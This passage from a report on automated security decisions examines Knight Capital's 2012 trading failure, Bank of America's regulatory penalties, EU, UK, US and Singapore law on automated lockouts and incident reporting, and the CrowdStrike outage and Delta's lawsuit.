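- **July 2012:** Knight wrote new code for a stock exchange programme and reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician installed the new code on seven servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.
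- **1 August 2012:** The market opened. On the eighth server, the reused setting switched on the old code, which kept sending orders because it could no longer tell when to stop.

In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

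Between about 8.01 a.m. and the start of trading at 9.30, Knight's systems sent a group of employees 97 emails that contained the error "Power Peg disabled". The SEC considered these emails an opportunity to find the fault in time, although Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived. Even an employee who opened one might not have understood it, since Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier.

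### Limits that didn't stop anything

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares began to build up, but hadn't connected the limit to any control that could stop the router. The firm's total position that morning, counting both purchases and sales, was more than 3,000 times that limit.

Knight relied on people to watch the risk. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen when the market opened, but the screen didn't show the limits, so anyone watching had to know them. It also gave no automatic alerts and was delayed when trading was heavy.

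Knight could have caught the fault with a simple comparison of the orders leaving its router and those entering it, because the router was sending out far more shares than customers had ordered. The SEC faulted Knight for not making this comparison and for having no procedure to halt the router when it behaved abnormally. A SOC could similarly compare the number of accounts its detector flags with the number its software disables.

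The staff made things worse by attempting a rollback. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so the old code on those servers responded to the reused setting and began sending unwanted orders too. Restoring an earlier state is safe only if that state was sound, and the staff had not yet found the cause of the problem. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. With such guidance, they could have stopped the trading before looking for the cause.

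### Reviews that listed the controls

Before the failure, Knight's compliance department had worked with business and technology staff to review the firm's controls and concluded that the controls met the SEC's market access rule. The rule requires brokers to have controls against erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits.

According to the SEC, this assessment consisted largely of listing existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. Nobody considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Later reviews had the same gap, and employees disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate a control or just confirm that it existed. The written description of the controls also left out an important trading desk until July 2012, nearly a year after the rule took effect.

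An inventory of existing controls can't reveal a missing one. In the clerk's company, a reviewer using an inventory might confirm that the software checks the risk score, writes to the log and protects administrators, and find no problem. Asking how the company would stop 20,000 false lockouts would show whether the number of lockouts was capped.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used data from a disaster-recovery test to quote real prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system and added a line to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

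The rule required the chief executive to certify each year that the controls complied with it. In March 2012, he signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error and that he believed the controls complied, but it still found the certificate defective. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error, so the certification process didn't reveal that the router lacked a working limit.

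Knight agreed to pay $12 million and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls (SEC, 2013). The fine was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost. The SEC dated the violation from July 2011, more than a year before the failure, because the rule requires adequate controls whether or not anything has gone wrong.

### The defence that freezing accounts prevents fraud

U.S. Bank also froze unemployment benefit accounts in the summer of 2020 and made cardholders verify their identity to regain access. Banking Dive reports that in December 2023 the CFPB ordered the bank to pay $20.7 million, including a $15 million penalty, and the OCC fined it another $15 million.

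The bank argued that the volume of state unemployment benefits it had to distribute had risen 40-fold and that extended holds affected only a small portion of cardholders. It also claimed to have prevented more than $375 million of fraud. If that figure is right, the defence is serious. The CFPB ordered payments of about $5.7 million, apart from the penalty. Even if the true harm to cardholders was ten times that, the freezes may have prevented far more loss than they caused.

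But the $375 million seems to come from comparing the account freezes with doing nothing. To justify the extended holds, the bank would need to show how much of that fraud would still have got through if it had frozen the same accounts but checked identities within a day or two. That amount might be very small, since quick checks could have stopped many of the same thieves.

The benefits and harms also fell on different people. Bank of America said its measures saved taxpayers money, while cardholders went without income. The earlier threshold for automatic blocking counts a dollar lost by an unemployed person the same as a dollar saved by a state. The unfairness test the CFPB applied to the bank is narrower, because it weighs injury to consumers against benefits to consumers or competition. Savings for taxpayers may therefore count for less than a bank would expect.

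The CFPB ended the U.S. Bank order in September 2025, more than three years early. The agency said it did so because the bank had paid the penalty and redress and made the required changes, according to the law firm Orrick (2025). Banking Dive adds that the agency waived any alleged non-compliance.

Regulators can penalise a firm for a lockout even when no detector caused it. In 2024, the CFPB imposed a $1.5 million penalty on a credit union after a change of banking platform left members without online and mobile access for extended periods, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Terminates Consent Order Against Credit Union Early* (2025). The agency ended the consent order within a year.

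### Too little detection at the same bank

In October 2026, regulators penalised Bank of America for almost the opposite failure. Banks must monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that enforces the rules against money laundering.

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) covers conduct from January 2018 to July 2025, so the bank was monitoring some customers too little while its filter was locking others out. This time, the bank admitted the facts and the violations. The U.S. Treasury put the penalties, including those from related actions, at more than $1.21 billion.

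The findings against Bank of America are a warning about how firms choose a detector's threshold. According to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), the bank's own tests repeatedly showed that its software gave some risks the wrong weight, but FinCEN found that management had focused on resources rather than on fixing the weaknesses. A 2021 recalibration lowered the weights overall, and the bank presented it as "case load reduction" with a "permissible" loss of suspicious activity reports. When the bank finally lowered its alert thresholds, it expected twice as many investigations and thought it would need about 750 more staff.

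In both cases, Bank of America had more suspicious activity than its staff could investigate. It let software reject benefit-card claims that nobody had examined, and it kept the thresholds in its money-laundering controls high enough to limit the number of alerts. A SOC with too few analysts can make either mistake. It can let software lock people out without prompt review, or it can make the detector less sensitive until analysts can keep up with the alerts.

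The fines alone don't show that blocking too many customers is the cheaper mistake. The $1.21 billion in penalties for money-laundering failures in 2026 was more than five times the $225 million in fines in the benefit-card case, but the failures had lasted for more than seven years and the penalties also covered breaches of sanctions law. The benefit-card case also led to redress, which the CFPB expected to cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Legal 500 reports that FinCEN considered closer monitoring or restrictions on particular products acceptable alternatives to closing every risky account, as long as the bank responded in proportion to the risk.

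### How the cases compare

The table sets out what the regulators found in the three cases with the most detailed findings.

| | Bank of America, benefit cards | Knight Capital | Bank of America, money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | The bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would make errors | The reviews never considered a router malfunction | The bank's own tests found the weaknesses |
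| Testing | No finding | Nobody retested the old code or checked the installation | The bank tested but didn't fix what it found |
| Limits | No finding about a cap on freezes | The limits couldn't stop orders | For most of the period, the bank had no objective limit on missed cases |
| Warnings | The bank knew that EDD was overwhelmed | Staff didn't act on 97 emails | Validation reports repeatedly flagged problems |
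| Recourse | Central to the finding of unfairness | Not at issue | Not at issue |
| Responsibility | The board must ensure compliance | The chief executive had to certify the controls | The bank had to name someone to run day-to-day compliance |

A regulator can easily meet the "knew or should have known" standard, because every detector makes errors and every competent deployer knows that. A deployer therefore can't defend itself by saying that it didn't expect any false positives. The SEC was stricter with Knight in one respect. It expected the firm to prepare for a router malfunction whatever the cause, though it didn't claim that Knight should have predicted this particular chain of mistakes. By the same reasoning, the company in the clock-drift scenario couldn't excuse its mass lockout by saying that nobody had anticipated clock drift.

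The CFPB and the SEC also asked for different remedies. The CFPB wanted Bank of America to look at more evidence before it froze an account, which probably means more work for people, while the SEC wanted Knight to rely less on people. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that the SEC criticized Knight for depending on human monitoring instead of automated alerts.

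The difference makes sense given how quickly the harm grew in each case. Knight's software made about 1,500 trades a second, and the eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute it ran. At that rate, a supervisor who took five minutes to understand the screen would have added about $50 million to the loss. A frozen benefit account does little harm in the first few minutes but a great deal over several weeks, so a person has time to correct the mistake if the cardholder can reach one. An automated defence that can disable thousands of accounts has both problems, so it needs an automatic cap as well as people who can correct its mistakes.

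Bank of America's case also shows a limit of auditing against an action envelope. The bank had authorised its software to reject claims and freeze accounts on a single match, and the software did so. If an auditor using SecODD, the audit framework described earlier, took that policy as the declared domain, they would find that the software had mostly stayed inside it, and the first term of the accountability formula would be zero. But the regulators objected to the policy itself, so a company also needs someone to ask whether its envelope is lawful and fair to the people it affects.

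The regulators acted against the firms in all three cases, and none of the orders penalises an individual. The SEC did not name the technician who missed the eighth server. It criticised Knight for having no procedure that required a second person to check the work. This is an exception to the pattern Elish describes, in which the nearest operator takes the blame, perhaps because the SEC had a rule about the firm's controls and more than a year to investigate.

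But holding a firm responsible can leave unclear who inside it should have acted. The CFPB's order partly addresses this by making Bank of America's board ultimately responsible for compliance. Knight's chief executive had a similar duty before the failure, but his signature did little good because the reviewers he relied on hadn't asked the right question. Whoever is accountable needs evidence that the limits work, for example from a drill that tests whether the software can exceed its cap.

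### What a settlement can establish

When Bank of America settled in 2022 and Knight in 2013, they admitted the facts that gave the regulators jurisdiction but neither admitted nor denied the other findings. No court heard the evidence or decided whether the regulators had interpreted the law correctly. A firm may settle because it expects to lose, but it may also want to avoid years of legal costs and bad publicity. Bank of America's admissions in 2026 make those findings stronger evidence, although the admissions also came from a negotiated settlement.

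Other firms still pay attention to such orders. WilmerHale noted that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the market access rule, so brokers could use the Knight order as a sign of what the agency expected. Several CFPB orders ended early, which suggests that a later regulator may take a different view.

Each result also depended on industry-specific rules. Knight broke a rule requiring brokers to have preset limits, but an ordinary employer has no such duty when its software disables staff accounts. US law required Bank of America to investigate its customers' claims about electronic payments. If the bank's security software had wrongly locked out its own payroll clerk, neither rule would have helped her. She would have had to rely on other protections, such as data-protection rules on automated decisions or the terms of her employment.

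## What the law requires when a machine blocks a user

The payroll clerk works in Leeds, so UK law determines what her employer owes her after a wrongful lockout. If the same software also locked out a payroll clerk in the company's Dublin office, his case would fall under European Union law, which has some of the most detailed rules on automated decisions. The rule best known in the security industry, the human-oversight duty in the EU's AI Act, probably wouldn't apply to him.

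### The AI Act and security software

Article 14 of the AI Act applies only to "high-risk" AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026. Most security software isn't on the list of such systems, so the text doesn't support security vendors' frequent claim that Article 14 governs every automated SOC.

Some automation isn't an AI system under the Act. An AI system infers from its inputs how to produce an output, and recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A playbook that disables any account used in two countries within an hour is therefore outside the Act, however many people it locks out. If the playbook acts on a machine-learning risk score, the model that produces the score probably is an AI system, and it must then be determined whether that system is high-risk.

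The closest entry on the high-risk list in Annex III is for critical infrastructure. It covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes". The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives software that monitors an energy grid's networks for intruders as an example of a system that is not high-risk.

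But the software in that example only alerts staff and runs separately from the systems that control the grid. Suppose instead that a security tool can isolate computers at a waterworks, and it mistakenly cuts off the one that operators use to control the pressure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, defines a safety component partly by whether its failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". This tool seems to meet that definition. Recital 55 suggests otherwise, but a recital only helps to interpret an article and can't override it. The entry very probably doesn't cover an ordinary office's security software, but whether it covers a tool that can disable a plant's controls is unsettled.

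The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) won't settle it either. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

### Security tools that judge workers

A security tool is more likely to become high-risk through Annex III's employment entry. This includes AI that makes decisions about ending a working relationship, or that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour.

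The European Commission's *Employment* page describes a tutoring platform whose software suspends self-employed tutors for a month if their ratings stay low, and later deactivates them permanently. The Commission treats this as termination because the tutors can no longer work through the platform. The tutors were removed over poor ratings rather than a security alert, but a fraud detector that permanently removes a driver has the same effect and would probably count too. The Dublin clerk loses a morning but keeps his job, so his lockout doesn't look like termination.

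Insider-risk software is harder to classify. It scores employees on how likely they are to steal data, using signs such as unusual downloads or late-night sign-ins. A vendor could compare it to the Commission's example of a parcel-tracking system, which is outside the entry because any monitoring of workers is incidental. That comparison is weak for software whose purpose is to judge whether an employee is dishonest, though it works for a detector that looks for stolen accounts.

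A system with a listed use can sometimes be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does only a narrow task or has no material influence on decisions. The vendor makes this assessment itself but, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, where a deployer can look it up before buying. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that this affects monitoring tools that score behaviour. Insider-risk software would generally be such a tool.

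Software that only checks a user's face or fingerprint to confirm their identity at sign-in is not high-risk under the biometrics entry.

AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, can be classed as high-risk by a separate route. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* described a Commission document that would have classed AI cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices as high-risk. That document predates the July definition, which concerns the safety of people and property, so it may no longer be a good guide. It also concerned security built into devices, not a SOC's own software.

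### What the Act requires of a high-risk system

Even for a high-risk system, Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The Act requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, and two people must normally confirm it. A system with a human on the loop could therefore satisfy Article 14 if that person can really intervene, but a fully autonomous system would have trouble meeting it.

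Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, so deleting them after 90 days would normally break the rule. Logs kept for six months would still be available to an auditor who examines a November lockout in March, but perhaps not to a court that hears the case two years later.

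Article 26 also requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An analyst with 48 seconds per request arguably lacks that support. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights must stop using it and inform the vendor and the authorities.

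None of these duties applies yet. The July regulation postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says these dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't plan on another extension. The duties generally apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Security vendors update their detectors all the time, and it isn't clear how large an update would have to be to count as a significant change.

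Every deployer of AI, including a SOC, must already take measures to help its staff understand the AI they use. The July regulation made clear that deployers needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

### When a lockout is a significant decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, matters more to the Dublin clerk. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing of their data and has a legal effect on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The right applies whether the software is a language-model agent or a short script.

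A legal effect changes someone's rights, for example by cancelling a contract or refusing a benefit. Under guidance endorsed by the EU's data protection authorities, whether an effect is similarly significant depends on whether the decision seriously affects the person's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes the person from something. Some typical lockouts would probably be classified as follows.

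| Lockout | Significant effect? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An employee loses email for an hour | Almost certainly not | It is brief and leaves no lasting harm |
| An hourly-paid worker can't sign in for a week and loses the pay | Probably | The worker loses a substantial part of a month's income |
| A bank freezes the account that receives someone's wages for two weeks | Yes | The person may be unable to pay for rent or food |
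| A work platform removes a driver for suspected fraud | Yes | The driver loses a livelihood and stands accused of dishonesty |

What the law requires can depend on the person's situation. An hour without email could matter a great deal to someone with a deadline for accepting a job.

Whether Article 22 applies can also depend on how long the account stays locked. If the software blocks the hourly worker at 9 a.m. and an analyst restores the account at 10, the effect is trivial, which can keep the lockout outside Article 22. If nobody looks at the block until the following week, the worker loses a week's pay.

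Article 22 lets an organisation make a significant decision automatically only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Employees can seldom consent freely, because refusing might harm them at work. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

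Under Recital 71, the purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions include fraud prevention and the security of a service. A deployer can rely on this only if such a law exists. Banks come closest to having one. The EU's payment services directive allows a bank to block a card or other payment instrument on suspicion of fraud if its contract provides for this. The bank must tell the customer, normally before the block or immediately afterwards, and lift the block once the reason for it has gone. The directive doesn't address whether software may decide alone.

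Without such a law, the deployer would usually have to argue that automatic blocking is necessary for the contract. That argument is good for an immediate, temporary block on an account that a thief may be emptying, but weak for keeping the block in place for two weeks, because a person could have reviewed it on the first day. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it instead. That change would help deployers justify the first block more than the two-week delay.

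### Uber's fraud reviewers

The best-known test of human review under Article 22 came from drivers Uber had removed for alleged fraud. Uber's software had flagged them, but the company argued that the decisions weren't solely automated because specialist staff had reviewed each case.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected that argument. It held that Uber hadn't shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber hadn't adequately explained the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge, and the reviewers hadn't discussed the accusations with the drivers before removing them. Losing access to the app significantly affected the drivers, so Article 22 applied. The court ordered Uber to explain the decisions, and a lower court later imposed €584,000 in penalties because Uber's explanations to two drivers were inadequate.

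Under this reasoning, a company needs more than an approval button: it needs evidence that its reviewers could reach a different conclusion and sometimes did. Ghanem's seven conditions for effective review would provide roughly that. The court's standard may even be harder to meet in one respect, since an analyst who approves hundreds of lockouts in a shift can't talk to each user first. But the ruling concerned permanent removal. In the same dispute, the Amsterdam District Court found in 2021 that an automatic block lasting only until the driver contacted Uber had no lasting effect and so fell outside Article 22. A lower court's finding on one set of facts is weak authority, but those facts resemble the usual practice in a SOC, where software blocks a user immediately and a person decides what happens next.

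### Scores, explanations and platform work

The EU's Court of Justice has since widened what counts as a decision. In December 2023, it ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank receiving it made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, because both companies might otherwise avoid responsibility for how the score was produced.

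An identity provider may rate an account as high-risk, and a customer's policy may then block the account based on that rating alone. By analogy with the SCHUFA ruling, the rating itself could be an Article 22 decision if the block has a significant effect. But SCHUFA calculated scores for its own purposes, while a security vendor often processes data on its customer's instructions. In that case, the customer would probably remain responsible for the decision under data protection law.

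In February 2025, the court ruled on what a person can learn about such a decision. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to an authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

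An adequate explanation for a significant lockout might be that the software would have left the account open if the sign-in had come from a familiar device. A company can truthfully say that only if it saved the evidence behind the lockout and can test what the software would have done without that evidence.

The EU's newer Platform Work Directive goes further for people who work through platforms, requiring a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and answer a request for review within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law, so the rules in force depend on the country.

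The directive comes much closer to requiring a human in the loop than the AI Act or the GDPR. Read literally, it would even stop a platform from automatically locking a driver's account after someone stole the password. The legislators were mainly thinking of algorithms that manage and dismiss workers, so a court might read it more narrowly. Until one does, a platform could cancel the suspicious session and ask for a second factor, which arguably protects the account without restricting the driver.

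### The UK's 2025 reform

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law from February 2026. UK organisations may now make significant automated decisions for most purposes without relying on one of the three exceptions. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data.

The organisation must still tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so symbolic review wouldn't exempt a UK company from these duties either.

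A morning's lockout probably isn't a significant decision for the clerk in Leeds. If the lockout lasted long enough to become one, her employer could defend letting the software act alone more easily than it could in Dublin, but would still need someone to deal with her complaint.

### Appeals against suspended platform accounts

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services that host users' content to state their reasons when they suspend an account for content they consider illegal or contrary to their terms. The service must provide this statement by the time the suspension begins, and it must include the facts relied on, the rule the user allegedly broke, whether automated tools were involved, and how to challenge the decision.

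Online platforms, which publish users' content, must also accept complaints for at least six months, free of charge. A person must take part in deciding each complaint, even if software suspended the account on its own. The user can then go to a certified dispute body, whose decision isn't binding, or to court. Small companies are generally exempt from the complaint and dispute rules but must still give reasons.

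Under these rules, a blog owner in the EU affected by the Blogger lockouts of August 2026 could argue that Google's emails were an inadequate statement of the facts because they didn't identify the page or file at fault. An individual right of appeal is less useful against an error that affects hundreds of blogs at once.

In 2024, the Amsterdam District Court applied both this law and the GDPR to X, the social network. X's software had restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch privacy researcher, so that other users had trouble finding it. The court found that X hadn't given him proper reasons, and that the restriction significantly affected him because he used the account professionally. An automated restriction can therefore be significant even if the account still works.

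These rights depend on why the service locked the account. Dashlane suspended accounts because an attacker was guessing codes, and it had no complaint about anything the owners had stored. Such a lock seems to fall outside the duty to give reasons, although it may harm the owner more than many content decisions do. The rules also don't help either clerk against an employer that disables a work account.

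### When a self-inflicted outage must be reported

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to report major IT incidents. An incident counts only if it is unplanned and compromises the security of the firm's systems, but it needn't involve an attacker.

A bank might argue that a mass lockout wasn't unplanned, because its own policy required the software to disable flagged accounts. That argument seems weak if a broken signal caused the flags, because the bank planned only to block thieves.

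An incident without malicious access is generally major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two thresholds. The main ones for a lockout are

- more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 clients
- more than two hours' downtime of a service that supports a critical function, or an incident lasting more than 24 hours
- effects in at least two member states
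- costs and losses above €100,000.

Suppose a faulty fraud signal locks out 90,000 of a bank's 800,000 online customers, or about 11%, for three hours. The incident crosses two thresholds, one for the share of customers affected and one for downtime, because partial unavailability counts as downtime. If the signal had locked out 60,000 customers, or 7.5%, the incident would clearly cross only the downtime threshold. It might still cross the €100,000 cost threshold, which would take less than €2 in costs per affected customer.

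The bank must send a first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. A team that spends its first day wondering whether it is under attack could easily miss the first deadline. The analysts in Enriquez's account, who mistook Defender's restrictions for an intrusion, might have done so.

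The NIS2 directive has similar rules for larger organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services. Financial firms follow DORA's reporting rules instead. NIS2 defines an incident by its effect on the availability or security of data and services, so a lockout caused by the organisation's own security system can qualify. The organisation must report the incident if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to others. It must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. In the early warning, it must state whether it suspects a malicious act.

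NIS2 is a directive, so national laws supply many of the details, but an EU regulation sets common reporting thresholds for cloud providers and some other digital businesses. A cloud provider must report an outage if the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if more than 5% or more than one million of its EU users have limited access for over an hour. Microsoft said the Entra logging error affected a "small percentage" of users but gave no figure, so outsiders can't tell whether those lockouts reached the threshold.

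A lockout can also be a personal data breach under the GDPR if it stops people from reaching personal data they need. If a hospital's security system disables every doctor's account for an afternoon, patients may suffer because nobody can open their records. The hospital would have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. A company whose sales staff can't open their contact lists for an hour would normally only have to record the breach.

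### Who in management answers

DORA makes a financial firm's management body, usually its board, ultimately responsible for managing technology risk. The board must approve and oversee the firm's arrangements for managing this risk, and its members must keep their knowledge of it up to date. Buying the software from a vendor doesn't transfer this responsibility. Where national law allows, authorities can penalise the individual managers responsible for a breach.

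NIS2 similarly requires the management body to approve the organisation's security measures, oversee them and take training. Member states must make it possible to hold managers liable if the organisation fails in its security duties. For the most important organisations, authorities can seek a temporary ban on a chief executive who doesn't fix serious failings, but only after other measures have failed.

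Neither DORA nor NIS2 mentions action envelopes or requires a board to approve each cap on lockouts. The board can delegate that to Ghanem's accountable owner, such as the head of security. But a board that approves automated containment without asking how many people the software could lock out would struggle to show that it had overseen the risk. Knight Capital's chief executive signed a certificate about controls that nobody had properly tested, and a board could easily make the same mistake under DORA or NIS2.

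The AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign oversight to competent people, but the assignment doesn't make them personally liable when the system fails.

### The United States and Singapore

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22. A person's rights depend on the industry and the state, so the cardholders Bank of America locked out had protection that a locked-out employee would lack. California's rules on automated decisions are closer to the European approach. From January 2027, covered businesses that use software to replace human judgement in significant decisions, such as suspending or dismissing a worker, must give notice and explain how they used it. People can generally opt out or appeal to a human. A routine lockout is unlikely to qualify as a significant decision, but removing a gig worker might.

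US reporting duties also vary by industry. Under a rule that federal bank regulators adopted in 2021, a bank must notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that it has had a serious computer-security incident. The regulators' examples include a failed system change that causes widespread outages for customers and employees, and a mass lockout caused by the bank's own software would fit that example well. Listed companies must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. That rule applies to an "unauthorized occurrence", a term that fits poorly when software enforces a policy the company approved, although the SEC has accepted that an accident can qualify.

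Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents asks organisations to divide responsibility clearly among developers, deployers, operators and users, and to check that human oversight stays effective over time, because people may come to trust an agent too much. The framework is voluntary, but a company whose agent locks out its customers is still subject to Singapore's existing laws and its own contracts.

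## How the loss is divided among customer, vendor and service provider

Suppose a faulty detector locks out 2,000 of the payroll clerk's colleagues for a day, and her company loses $12 million in profit and recovery costs. The laws on automated decisions and incident reporting mostly concern what the company owes other people. Several firms contributed to the lockout, and whether the company can pass its own loss on to them depends mainly on its contracts.

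### Who controls what

| Party | What it controls | Whom it can blame |
|---|---|---|
| Security vendor | The detector, its updates and the confidence it reports | The customer, for blocking people on an alert alone |
| Identity provider | The platform that passes on the risk signal and enforces the block | The vendor for the false signal, or the customer for the policy |
| Managed service provider | The playbook, its cap and the staff on duty | The vendor for the false alerts, or the customer for approving the playbook |
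| Customer | The action envelope, the protected accounts and the recovery plan | All three |

These excuses can all be partly true. In the Entra lockouts, Microsoft could point out that customers' own policies had blocked the users, and customers could reply that Microsoft had raised the alerts and offered no setting to limit the number of blocks.

D3 Security's *The 3 a.m. Question*, a marketing page for an automated SOC product, tells buyers that the organisation "stays liable for what the machine does". That is a fair starting point for claims by the buyer's customers and staff, but it doesn't settle whether the buyer can recover the money from a supplier. Kang and colleagues would look for the party that could have prevented or detected the failure. A court usually starts with the contract, which may put the loss on a different party.

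### The faulty update of 19 July 2024

The best-documented dispute of this kind followed the CrowdStrike outage, when CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their computers. The outage wasn't a lockout caused by a false positive, and it didn't involve a decision by an AI system.

CrowdStrike releases new versions of its endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, the Falcon sensor. Between releases, it sends small configuration files that help the sensor recognise new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the content of these files as "separate and distinct" from the sensor's AI.

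In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a template for spotting attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because CrowdStrike's tests, and the first files it released, had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor didn't need to look up the missing value.

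On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent its Falcon sensor a file that required a particular value in the 21st input. CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the file because it was designed on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 inputs. When the sensor tried to read the 21st, it went past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so an error there can bring down the whole computer. It also loads early during startup, which helps to explain why many machines crashed repeatedly.

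According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, CrowdStrike's update file was live for 78 minutes and crashed more than eight million devices. Withdrawing the file stopped the spread but didn't repair the machines that had already failed. Ten days later, about 99% of Windows sensors were back online.

CrowdStrike had tested the template with twelve fixed automated cases and a separate stress test, but none of these tests used a specific value in the 21st position. It also didn't release the new file in stages. In its root-cause report, the company concluded that it should have, and described a new process in which a file goes to a small group of machines first and to larger groups only after a waiting period. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, and checked the results before continuing, about 85,000 would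 have failed.

A customer that had delayed new versions of the sensor before the outage could still have received the faulty file immediately. Customers have since gained more control over when and where they receive such files.

### Delta's claim

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, affecting more than a million customers, according to AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Delta puts its loss at more than $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, and CrowdStrike has sued Delta in turn.

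In the latest reported ruling on Delta's claims, on 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let most of the case continue. She allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence, a much more serious lack of care than an ordinary mistake. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that she cited a public admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong". She also allowed a claim for computer trespass, based on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike installed the update even though Delta had opted out of automatic updates.

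The judge rejected Delta's fraud allegations about the period before the two companies signed their contract in June 2022. CRN reports that the whole fraud claim was dismissed, but it quotes the ruling as calling the claim "more limited", so part of it may have survived. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability and consumer protection claims.

At this stage, a judge decides whether the claimant's allegations would be enough if they were true, not whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta can try to prove its case. In March 2026, the two sides were still exchanging evidence.

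The root-cause report helps both CrowdStrike and Delta. The tests it describes make it hard to argue that CrowdStrike took no care, while the lack of a staged release is probably Delta's best point. But Delta may not be able to rely on the improvements CrowdStrike made afterwards, since US courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of earlier negligence, because doing so would discourage companies from fixing faults.

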